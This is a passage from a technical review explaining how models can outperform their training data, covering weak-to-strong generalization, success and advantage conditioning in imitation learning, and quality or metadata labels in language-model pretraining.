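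The training text contained the single facts and up to 80,000 two-step examples that one demonstrator could answer alone. Accuracy on the questions that crossed clusters rose steadily with the number of examples and reached 34 percent, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut that guesses the most common answer of the right type. Writing the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37 percent, but doing the same for the two-step examples made no difference.

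The model had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, so its errors came from combining them. When the researchers trained it to name the intermediate entity before answering, accuracy rose to over 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, since each step now requires a fact that some demonstrator wrote down.

Why would a model learn to combine facts at all? The paper's answer is that combining can be simpler than memorising. A table of answers to two-step questions needs one entry for each of the |D| training examples. A model that looks up one fact and then another needs only the |F| single facts, plus a fixed cost κ for chaining the lookups. A learner that prefers the simpler solution will therefore combine facts once

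|D| ≥ |F| + κ.

The 80,000 examples outnumber the 54,500 facts, so by this argument the model should have combined facts reliably unless κ is large. At 34 percent it clearly didn't, which suggests that real networks are less strictly biased toward simple solutions than the argument assumes. The argument also implies that very narrow specialists are a problem, because two linked facts provide a training example only if the same demonstrator knows both. The more finely knowledge is divided, the fewer such examples the data contain.

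### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model can also outperform its source when it learns from a single weaker model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. They first fine-tuned the small model, the teacher, on correct labels. They then had it label new examples and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to set a ceiling for the student's performance.

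Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

Students from the GPT-4 family beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of it with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40 percent when teacher and student were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students recovered only about 10 percent.

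The student meets the formal definition of transcendence if the teacher counts as its only demonstrator. But the student had already learned from a huge amount of human text, much of it presumably better than the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage, and warn that it may make strong abilities easier to draw out than they would be in a system whose abilities exceed anything in human writing. The experiments therefore show a model exceeding the data from its last round of training, which is a weaker result than exceeding all the data it learned from.

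### Why the student doesn't copy all the mistakes

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a student that simply fitted unlimited labels from its teacher would copy the teacher perfectly, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. They explain the gains mainly by the student's existing ability to do much of the task, with the labels mostly indicating which task it is. A few thousand roughly correct labels may be enough for that.

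The teacher's mistakes also seem hard to imitate. Larger students agreed with them less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. The researchers strengthened this effect by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradict the teacher. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

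But the students did copy some mistakes, and they copied more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often peaked and then fell before the end of its first pass through the labels. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the teacher contributes knowledge too. They trained 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 of the language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, passing their fine-tuned teachers' average of 79.2 percent. Students trained on correct labels reached 86.3 percent. Students gained more when they and their teachers initially made different mistakes. The correlation between their similarity and the gain was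 −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

Goel and colleagues then examined the questions where the teacher and the correctly trained student disagreed. When only the correctly trained student was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9 percent of the time, evidently because of what it had learned before. When only the teacher was right, the weakly trained student was right 42.2 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of this is probably luck, since Burns and colleagues had reduced these tasks to two possible answers, and any retrained student would get a few right by chance. Still, the results suggest that weak-to-strong training works partly by pooling the knowledge of two specialists, the student and the teacher. There may be less to pool in future, because across 130 language models, the more accurate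 ones made more similar mistakes.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which mistakes a student inherits in a simple mathematical setting. When a linear student learns from a teacher, it inherits the errors it can represent and drops the rest. It also misses any part of the truth that it can't represent. For the main type of student they study, the improvement in squared error is

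teacher's error that the student drops − truth that the student misses.

The most accurate teacher therefore isn't always the best one. In one pair of examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also construct two situations that can't be told apart without some correct labels, even though the student beats a given teacher in one and does worse than it in the other.

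The filtering can be very effective. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes simple networks in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions, the same kind of student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

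### When it fails

If the labels mainly draw out what a student has already learned, a student that has learned little should gain little from them. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), using 154 saved copies of the language model Pythia and 317 of OLMo from different stages of pre-training. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, and their teachers had about 1 billion. The earliest students, including the first 15 copies of Pythia, essentially failed to outperform their teachers. Later ones did outperform them, but the improvement levelled off, probably because of errors in the teacher's labels. The tests covered only judgments of how helpful or harmless an answer was. Pre-training seems to matter a great deal for language models, though it isn't necessary in every mathematical setting, since Oliveira and Paquette's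 networks improve without it.

Unfamiliar data can also undo the effect. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used a teacher trained on ordinary photographs to label corrupted ones. The student did worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 types of corruption. The researchers got better results by using several teachers and adjusting each one's weight during training. The most accurate teacher usually got the largest weight, although the method had no information about the teachers' accuracy.

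Another danger is a misleading pattern in the data. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a teacher may partly judge the animal by the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a regression problem with such a pattern. With enough labels, the student always beats the teacher if exceptions, such as cows in deserts, are as common in the teacher's training data as in the data the teacher labels. If they aren't, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows.

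More labels can't correct a consistent bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its own framework, that training on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a good teacher needs to be both accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. When the data are unfamiliar, labels that are both confident and wrong can make the student's training fail entirely, according to *Trust Functions* (2026).

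A student may also learn the wrong task. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines two related approaches, one that trains a model only on easy questions and one that uses no correct labels. When comments differed in both truth and political leaning, most methods identified the political leaning even when the prompt asked about truth. No method was reliable across the tests. Training on weak labels may be less vulnerable, because the labels contain some information about the intended task, but the problem is likely to be worst where the labels are poorest.

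AI agents devised the methods that recover the most of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93 percent, searches the student's internal representations for a pattern that separates true from false judgments, then gives more weight to the teacher's labels that agree with that pattern.

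The students never trained on correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on those labels. The agents therefore developed their methods partly from feedback that a weak teacher could not have given. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When one leading method was tried on Claude Sonnet 4, a production-scale model, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

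### What pooling cannot supply

Even a perfect method of this kind, with a PGR of 1, only makes the student do as well as it would have done with correct labels. Goel and colleagues estimate a higher ceiling on their tasks by adding the questions that only the teacher gets right, which raises it from 86.3 percent for correct labels alone to 89.2 percent. Neither model can answer the remaining questions.

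Abreu and colleagues exclude what they call skill discovery from their framework. Combining facts can produce statements that nobody has made before, some of which could be valuable. But every correct answer in their experiments either appears in some demonstrator's text or follows from two facts that do. If no demonstrator knows where Glimmerhold died and no other facts imply it, the model can only guess, and nothing in its training data would show whether the guess was right.

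## Asking a model for the choices that preceded good results

Voting and pooling don't require a record of outcomes. When the data include one, a model can learn which choices tend to come before good results, even if few demonstrators made them. For example, a vote would suppress a chess sacrifice that only 5 percent of players play. Suppose the sacrifice always wins, while players overall win half their games from that position. If a model imitated only the winners, the sacrifice's share of moves would rise from 5 to 10 percent, because the winners include everyone who played it but fewer than half of the others.

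### Labelling attempts with their results

The general method is to label every recorded attempt with its result, train a model by imitation to predict each action from the situation and the label, and then ask it for a high result. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2019 as upside-down reinforcement learning. The model takes the reward as an input and outputs an action, whereas many reinforcement learning systems predict rewards to choose actions. The Decision Transformer made the idea popular in 2021. Language models can be trained in a similar way on text labeled by quality.

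The label is usually the return-to-go, the total reward from the current step to the end of the attempt. If an attempt earns 3, 0 and 5 points in three steps, its labels are 8, 5 and 5. Once the model is trained, the user enters a target return, the model chooses an action, and the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target before the next step (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

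On a benchmark of simulated walking and running robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 points, compared with 47.7 for plain imitation. Rawat also reports that a much smaller network, with no transformer, did about as well on most tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the return label rather than the type of network.

### How much it helps to imitate successes

The simplest case, called success conditioning, uses only two labels, success and failure, and the model imitates the attempts that succeeded. Developers of language models use it when they sample many answers from a model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out how much it helps.

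Let p(a) be the share of attempts that made choice a, s(a) the probability that this choice leads to success, and m = Σ p(a) s(a) the overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of choice a among the successful attempts is

p₊(a) = p(a) s(a) / m.

A model that copies these new shares has a success rate of

Σ p₊(a) s(a) = Σ p(a) s(a)² / m = (m² + Var(s)) / m = m + Var(s)/m.

The second step uses the fact that the average of a quantity's square equals the square of its average plus its variance. Variance is never negative, so the success rate can't fall. How much it rises depends on how much the choice affects the result.

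If two equally common choices succeed 10 and 90 percent of the time, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so the success rate rises from 50 to 82 percent. Russo gives an example where the two choices succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. The success rate then rises from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the improvement that would come from always making the better choice.

Success conditioning doesn't always beat the best demonstrator. Suppose three doctors each use their own treatment on all their patients, and the treatments cure 40, 50 and 60 percent. Imitating only the treatments that ended in a cure raises the model's cure rate from the doctors' average of 50 percent to 51.3 percent, still far below the best doctor's 60 percent.

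The result is better when different demonstrators are good at different things. Suppose the lawyer's and the cryptographer's methods each work 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent outside it, and both people attempt the same number of problems in each field. A model that imitates all their attempts solves 60 percent of problems. A model that imitates only the successful attempts uses the specialist's methods three times out of four and solves 75 percent.

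Success conditioning can produce large relative gains even when success is rare. Suppose one of ten equally common approaches works 10 percent of the time and the other nine each work 1 percent of the time. Success conditioning triples the success rate, from 1.9 to 5.7 percent. But 1,000 attempts would produce only about 19 successes to learn from.

For tasks with many steps, Russo proves that the chance of success from any situation rises, in relative terms, by at least Var(s)/m², where the mean and variance are now those of the choices in that situation. This quantity also equals a standard measure of how far the policy has moved:

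Σ (p₊(a) − p(a))² / p(a) = Var(s)/m².

In the example with success rates of 10 and 90 percent, both sides are 0.64. A developer can therefore estimate the gain by comparing the old and new models' probabilities, without trying out the new model. If the two models behave almost identically, success conditioning has produced almost no gain.

One round of this method can multiply a choice's share by at most 1/m, and a choice that nobody made stays at zero. If the doctors adopted the new mix of treatments, recorded fresh results and repeated this ten times, the cure rate would reach 58.3 percent. Russo shows that collecting fresh results after every small training step turns success conditioning into REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Even then, the training doesn't require the model to try new choices, so progress can stall.

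These guarantees assume unlimited data, a perfect fit and a definition of success that matches the real goal. They also assume the records include whatever the demonstrators based their choices on. If doctors gave a harsh treatment mainly to healthier patients, and the records don't mention patients' health, the treatment will look better than it is.

Russo shows that if the fit is imperfect, the success rate can differ from the ideal rate by at most √(MΔ/2). Δ is the model's excess loss over a whole successful attempt. M is the largest ratio, across all situations, between how often the successful attempts reached a situation and how often a perfect imitator of them would. When each action fully determines what comes next, as in writing text, M is 1, and an excess loss of 0.02 changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. When chance is involved, M can be larger, because the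 successful attempts include luck that the imitator can't reproduce.

### When the result was luck

Luck is a bigger problem when the user asks for a particular result. Suppose the data are split evenly between a sure payment of 4 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every attempt that earned 10 was a gamble, so a model asked for 10 always gambles. It earns 1 on average, whereas imitating all the attempts equally would earn 2.5. More data wouldn't help, because the model has correctly learned which choice comes before a payout of 10.

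*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that asking for a modest result can also go wrong. In its example, one option always gives a reward of 1. Another, equally common in the data, gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. A third of the attempts that earned 1 took the risky option, so a model asked for 1 takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17.

Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, a model can reliably deliver a requested result z only under one condition:

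P(next situation | history, action) = P(next situation | history, action, z).

The condition is that knowing the result must not tell us anything about the chance events along the way. It holds whenever actions fully determine what follows, as they do, or nearly do, in most of the benchmarks where these methods did well. It fails for the gamble, because we can infer from a payout of 10 that the gambler won. It would also fail for a model asked for a highly cited paper, if citations depend partly on luck.

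This is consistent with Russo's guarantee. If success means a payout of 10, the model that always gambles has doubled its success rate from 5 to 10 percent. But the user wanted a high average payout, so this was a poor definition of success to choose.

Raising the threshold for success can help up to a point. Russo illustrates this with 100 options that pay between 0 and 1. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 and mostly pay close to 0 or 1. If success means a payout above 0.8, the reliable option succeeds about 92 percent of the time and a typical erratic one about 30 percent, so success conditioning favours the reliable option. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowers these rates to about 1.5 and 6 percent respectively, so success conditioning then favours the erratic options.

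### Separating skill from luck

One fix, which Russo uses in his analysis, is to assign success labels at random, with probability proportional to the payout. In the gamble example, a payout of 10 always counts as a success, a payout of 4 counts 40 percent of the time, and a payout of 0 never counts. The sure payment then has a success rate of 40 percent and the gamble 10 percent. This requires knowing the maximum payout, and the gain is still only that of one cautious round.

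A more thorough fix is to label each attempt with the average payout of its choice, which is 1 for the gamble and 4 for the sure payment. A model asked for 4 then always takes the sure payment.

| Training labels | What the user asks for | Share of sure payments | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50% | 2.5 |
| Actual payout | 10 | 0% | 1 |
| Random success label, proportional to payout | Success | 80% | 3.4 |
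| Average payout of the choice | 4 | 100% | 4 |

Averaging is easy with two choices, but in a long task hardly any two attempts are alike, so attempts that show the same behaviour must first be grouped together. Paster and colleagues developed ESPER to do this. One network sorts the attempts into groups, and another predicts what happens next from the situation, the action and the group. The first network learns to make its groups useless for this prediction, so that they don't separate lucky attempts from unlucky ones. It must also make them useful for predicting the demonstrators' actions, since otherwise it could put every attempt in one group. ESPER then labels the attempts using their group's average return and trains a model by imitation.

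In a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won 57 percent of its games and ESPER won 81 percent. The Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5 percent of them. The data came from a random player and a trained expert, and ESPER learned to distinguish levels of play that matched theirs. ESPER therefore seems to have picked out the expert rather than surpassed it.

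ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of how the environment behaves. Its training can also be sensitive to settings, and separate runs may group the attempts differently.

Return labels add little when plain imitation is already close to optimal. Rawat simulated a shop that sells perishable stock and faces random demand. Plain imitation earned 96.8 percent of the best achievable return, the Decision Transformer earned 96.3 percent, and the smaller return-conditioned network earned 97.0 percent.

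### Labelling actions by their advantage

A long attempt usually contains both good and bad actions, but a label for the whole attempt doesn't say which are which. Advantage conditioning labels each action by how much better things went afterwards than expected. It requires a value function V, which is a model that predicts the total future reward from a given situation. The advantage of an action, measured over the next N steps, is

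A = reward over those N steps + V(situation after N steps) − V(current situation).

The robotics company Physical Intelligence writes that it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time by learning from demonstrations, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. Its researchers Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used advantage conditioning in *π∗0.6* to improve a model that controls robot arms. The robot loses one point for every step and many points for failing, so for successful attempts the value function learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left.

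Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 300 steps. If it predicts 230 more after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the shirt slips during those 50 steps and the value function predicts 270 more, the advantage is −20.

Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The model learns to imitate both kinds, and the robot then runs with the label set to positive. Training begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then practises while people mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. These corrections always get the positive label. The team then retrains the value function and the robot's model on all the data for the task.

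Amin and colleagues compared the final model with a version that had not learned from practice. The final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and it failed about half as often. It also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. In a separate test that required a T-shirt's collar to face up, two rounds of 600 practice attempts raised the success rate to 97 percent.

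The labels can't account for all of the improvement, because the model also learned from new attempts. But when the researchers trained on the same data with two other reinforcement learning methods, both resulting models completed fewer laundry tasks per hour. The team aims to exceed the speed and reliability of people operating the robots by remote control, but its main comparisons are with other versions of the model, so it isn't clear whether the robots outperform the people who demonstrated the tasks.

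Advantage labels reduce the luck problem but don't remove it. In the gamble example, the expected payout is 2.5, so every sure payment gets a positive label, but so does every winning gamble. A model asked for a positive advantage would take the sure payment 91 percent of the time and earn about 3.7 on average. It would do worse if the value function were inaccurate.

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways robot systems lose the information in these labels. Subtracting one imperfect estimate from another and then applying a threshold can turn small errors into wrong labels, and a label given to the model as text may have little influence on the robot's movements. The researchers instead trained a classifier to predict the label directly from two moments in an attempt, and fed the label into every layer of the network that produces the movements.

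For each of two tasks, the training data consisted of 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with many retries. The robot stacked bowls successfully in 27 of 30 attempts and hung up a key in 17 of 30. The best earlier method of this kind succeeded 17 and 10 times, respectively. With so few attempts, the difference on the key task could be partly due to chance. The classifier learned to recognise progress through the task, not the quality of individual actions, so it may be less useful where progress is hard to see.

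### Going beyond the best result in the data

A user can also ask for a result better than any in the data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of choice a for a requested result z as

P(a | z) = P(a) P(z | a) / P(z).

If z never occurs in the data, this becomes 0/0, and the records don't determine an answer. A neural network will still output an action, but which one depends on how the network happens to generalise. As Rawat points out, the training objective doesn't constrain the output for such a z.

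If faster movements went with higher scores throughout the data, asking the model for an even higher score may produce faster movements. This could make the robot start dropping things, or it could work well, as asking for a higher score reportedly did when the Decision Transformer beat the best sequence in its data.

Another approach is to extrapolate what counts as good and then search for behaviour that achieves it. A method called T-REX starts with demonstrations ranked by quality and trains a reward model R to give the better of any two a higher score. The usual formula for the probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i is

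P(j better than i) = e^R(j) / (e^R(i) + e^R(j)).

Reinforcement learning is then used to find behaviour that maximises R, and this behaviour may be better than anything in the demonstrations. The system needs an environment to practise in, but it doesn't need access to the true reward. A successor, D-REX, generates the ranked demonstrations automatically.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) compared T-REX with its own method, MinSubFI. Instead of a ranking, MinSubFI uses a list of quantities to minimize, such as a spacecraft's speed and its distance from the landing pad, and trains a policy to beat the demonstrations on every one by a margin. In five of the six tests, all 100 demonstrations came from a single mediocre program, so a method that scored above their average had outperformed its demonstrator. The table shows the true rewards, which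 the methods were never given.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Plain imitation | T-REX | MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 76 | 194 | 70 | 199 | 198 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 112 | 284 | 164 | −171 | 268 |
| Hopping robot | 939 | 3441 | 671 | 1335 | 1470 |
| Running robot | 680 | 1483 | 1283 | 1017 | 1591 |
| Walking robot | 968 | 4293 | 526 | 20 | 1688 |
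| Landing a spacecraft, human demonstrations | 173 | 303 | −75 | −569 | 193 |

T-REX beat the average demonstration on three of the six tests, and its average beat the best single demonstration on one. MinSubFI beat the average demonstration on all six, though only narrowly with human demonstrations, and it beat the best demonstration on two. MinSubFI's advantage comes partly from its list of costs, which specifies in advance what to improve.

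T-REX's failures show the risk of extrapolating from a ranking. A pattern that separates good demonstrations from bad ones may no longer indicate quality once a system takes it much further than any demonstrator did. On the pole task, T-REX scored well but kept the pole upright with far more sideways movement than the demonstrations contained. Shah and colleagues also tried a version of T-REX that used their list of costs. It scored 2657 on the hopping robot, the highest of any method they tested, but only 90 on the walking robot.

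## Quality labels and what a model infers about its author

Most of the text that language models learn from has no recorded result, unlike a robot's attempt to fold a shirt, which succeeds or fails. Developers can still label the text with the site it came from or a rating from another model. They put the label in front of the text during training, and the user can later put the best label in front of a prompt.

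With labels, the model can learn facts and language from poor text without producing more poor text. Deleting the poor text would be simpler, but the model would lose those facts and that language.

### Tagging sentences as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored each sentence or line of code automatically and put a tag in front of it marking it as good or bad, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. They did this separately for three problems: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that violates the language's standard style guide.

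The tagged model's average toxicity score was 0.0011 when it was asked for good text, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on untagged text. The tagged model was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, so its lower toxicity did not come with weaker language skills. Introducing the tags only in a later stage of training worked less well. The tagged model could still produce bad output when given prompts designed to provoke it.

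The results for code were less favourable. Deleting the lowest-scoring files led to fewer style violations than tagging did. It was also the only method that matched ordinary training on programming problems when the models had 100 attempts at each.

### Naming the source

A label can also help a model learn more from its good sources. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. An eighth of the text described people whose details appeared 100 times during training. The other seven eighths was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million people, so few of them appeared twice. The junk cut the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20.

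Marking the start of each useful biography with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. Tripling the training then removed the loss, but without the token it left a threefold loss. The token had no meaning at first, so the model had to learn that the text after it contained facts worth storing. Marking the junk also worked, but real junk comes from too many websites for one label to be practical.

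In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real web pages. Their method, MeCo, puts the website's name in front of each page for the first 90 percent of training and leaves it out for the last 10 percent, so that the model also learns to work without it. A model that saw site names throughout training averaged 50.3 percent on ten tests when the prompts had no site name, compared with 55.7 percent for a model trained the ordinary way.

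With MeCo, a model of 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 percent after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion to reach the same score, so MeCo used 33 percent less data. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on one set of science questions but fell on three of the other tests. Each result comes from a single training run, though the researchers give evidence that repeated runs would differ little.

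Replacing every site name with a random string worked just as well, so the site's reputation can't explain this gain. The benefit seems to come from marking which pages come from the same site. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may organise what it learns better.

Choosing a good label for the prompt adds a separate benefit. A suitable site name raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2 percent, but raised the ordinary model's only from 55.7 to 55.8 percent. The name could be invented, such as one for a fictional quiz site.

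The effect was larger on common-sense questions when the prompt contained no worked examples. The model answered 54.7 percent correctly with no site name and 53.6 percent with the name of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. With the name of Fact Monster, a trivia site, it answered 60.9 percent correctly. In the main tests, the worked examples may already have shown the model what kind of text to produce, leaving less for the label to add.

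### Ratings from another model

A website's name is a rough guide to a page's quality, since good sites also have bad pages. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model rate each document's style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and concision. The model then gave the document an overall rating from 1 to 5, which they converted to a label from "low" to "high".

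A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with these labels averaged 48.7 percent across eight tests, compared with 43.1 percent for ordinary training. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 35.8 to 50.2 percent. The team had labelled only the documents in its mathematics and code collections. In other experiments, which continued training an existing model, labels reduced the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of up to 2.8, even after counting the computing used by the judge.

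In those experiments, the model trained with labels did about as well as the ordinary model when its prompt had no label. Better prompting alone doesn't explain the benefit of adding one, because the researchers also tried the labels in the ordinary model's prompts.

Labels helped less when the data were already good. In supervised fine-tuning on three collections of example answers, labels raised the average score by 0.8 to 1.7 points. This makes sense if labels work by separating good text from bad, since a carefully chosen collection contains little bad text.

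Labels also had mixed effects late in training. One model that had been trained on 18 trillion tokens solved 92.1 percent of the school mathematics problems. Further training on a mathematics collection lowered this to 78.3 percent without labels and to 87.5 percent with them. Labelled training raised the same model's score on one programming test from 59.0 to 70.0 percent, but lowered its score on another from 59.6 to 55.3 percent.

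For code, asking for a higher rating didn't always give better results. Cui and colleagues suspect that their judge, whose criteria suited prose, gave high ratings to conventional, repetitive code. If so, a model asked for the best code would produce more such code, whether or not it solved the problem. Replacing the one-word labels with short written critiques raised the average in one experiment from 53.1 to 55.7 percent, but critiques from a judge with the wrong criteria would have the same weakness.

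### When labels make a model worse

When a label always identifies the kind of text, learning to recognise it from the text alone does less to improve a model's predictions. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. Each grammar had five levels of rules, with two possible versions at each level, giving 2⁵ = 32 grammars. Depending on the run, labels showed which version a sequence used at none, one, three or all five levels. In the labelled runs, half the training sequences carried labels and half didn't.

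The researchers then gave each model the start of a sequence, without labels, and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically.

| Tokens given | No labels in training | One level labelled | Three levels labelled | All five labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 86% | 82% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained on the most labels failed almost completely, but given 25 or more, they did about as well as the model trained without labels or slightly better. Labelling one or three levels helped more than labelling all five.

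Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. If x is the prompt, y its continuation and j the label that the text would have had, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, j) p(j|x),

where the sum runs over all the possible labels. The first factor is the model's prediction for text of a known kind, and the second is its guess about which kind it has in front of it. Labels make the first easier to learn, but the model gets less practice at the second.

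Suppose a model trained with labels continues an encyclopedia article correctly 90 percent of the time if it recognises the source as an encyclopedia, and 20 percent of the time if it mistakes it for a joke page. For a model trained without labels, the figures are 80 and 20 percent. Given a full paragraph, both models recognise the encyclopedia, so the model trained with labels is more accurate, at 90 percent against 80. Given only a few words, the model trained with labels might recognise the encyclopedia half the time, and the other model nine times in ten. The model trained with labels would then be right 55 percent of the time, and the other 74 percent.

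Measurements inside the networks support this account. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the missing label from each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained on three or five levels of labels. Still, all the models predicted the next token about equally well on average, even near the start of a sequence, so it isn't clear why accuracy fell to zero.

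The problem need not arise in ordinary use. Gao and colleagues ended their training with unlabelled pages, and their main tests included five worked examples, which give a model plenty of evidence for inferring the label. A user can also supply the label, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

### Inferring skill without a label

The quality of a prompt can act as a label even when the prompt doesn't contain an explicit one. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model given badly written code is likely to continue it with more bad code, even if the user wants good code. Imitation training rewards this because code that starts badly in the training data usually continues badly.

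Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. The training text included the moves but not the players' ratings. A simple classifier could still use the model's activations to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for the same kind of classifier on an untrained network. Estimating the players' skill evidently helped the model predict their moves.

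Karvonen then changed this estimate directly. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 between weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a skill vector v, which he added to the activations x while the model played:

x′ = x + αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. The model played 5,000 games under each condition against the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Some games began normally, and others began after 20 random moves. The table shows the share of points the model won, with a draw counting as half.

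| | Normal opening | After 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 69.6% | 16.7% |
| Skill vector added | 72.3% | 43.2% |
| Skill vector subtracted | 11.9% | 5.9% |

In games that opened with random moves, the skill vector multiplied the model's score by 2.6. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like the play of very weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. In support, his classifier labeled 99.4 percent of these games low-skill. The skill vector didn't restore the score to the full 72.3 percent, perhaps because random positions are also unfamiliar and some are already lost.

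The gain was only 2.7 points when games began from normal openings. Even that may be slightly too high, since Karvonen reports the best of the settings he tried. He suggests that the model had little room to improve because the players in its training games had an average rating of 1690, above its own level. A higher estimate of their skill couldn't give the model the ability to find their moves.

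With Maia-2, the user enters the rating, so the network doesn't have to infer it. Jiao and colleagues examined whether a low rating makes the network lose information about the position or only use it differently. They trained classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's activations. The classifiers' accuracy was about 96 percent and hardly changed with the rating. Information about a threat was still present in the activations when the network was predicting the moves of a weak player who would overlook it.

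The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move, to pick the move that Maia-2 had chosen at its highest rating. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. The share still reached 80.0 percent when the final layer was trained only on activations from the highest rating. The activations at low ratings must therefore also contain the information needed for the better move.

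This recovered skill that Maia-2 already had. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that it gets right at high ratings, so the test couldn't show it playing better than its own best setting. They also trained a separate final layer for each concept, and these layers mostly made play worse in positions that depended on other concepts. No one has tested whether language models keep their knowledge in the same way when they imitate a novice.

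### How far a label can raise quality

The chess results suggest that a label can improve a model's output only by drawing on skill the model has already learned. The chess model Allie was also weaker than the 2500-rated players it was imitating.

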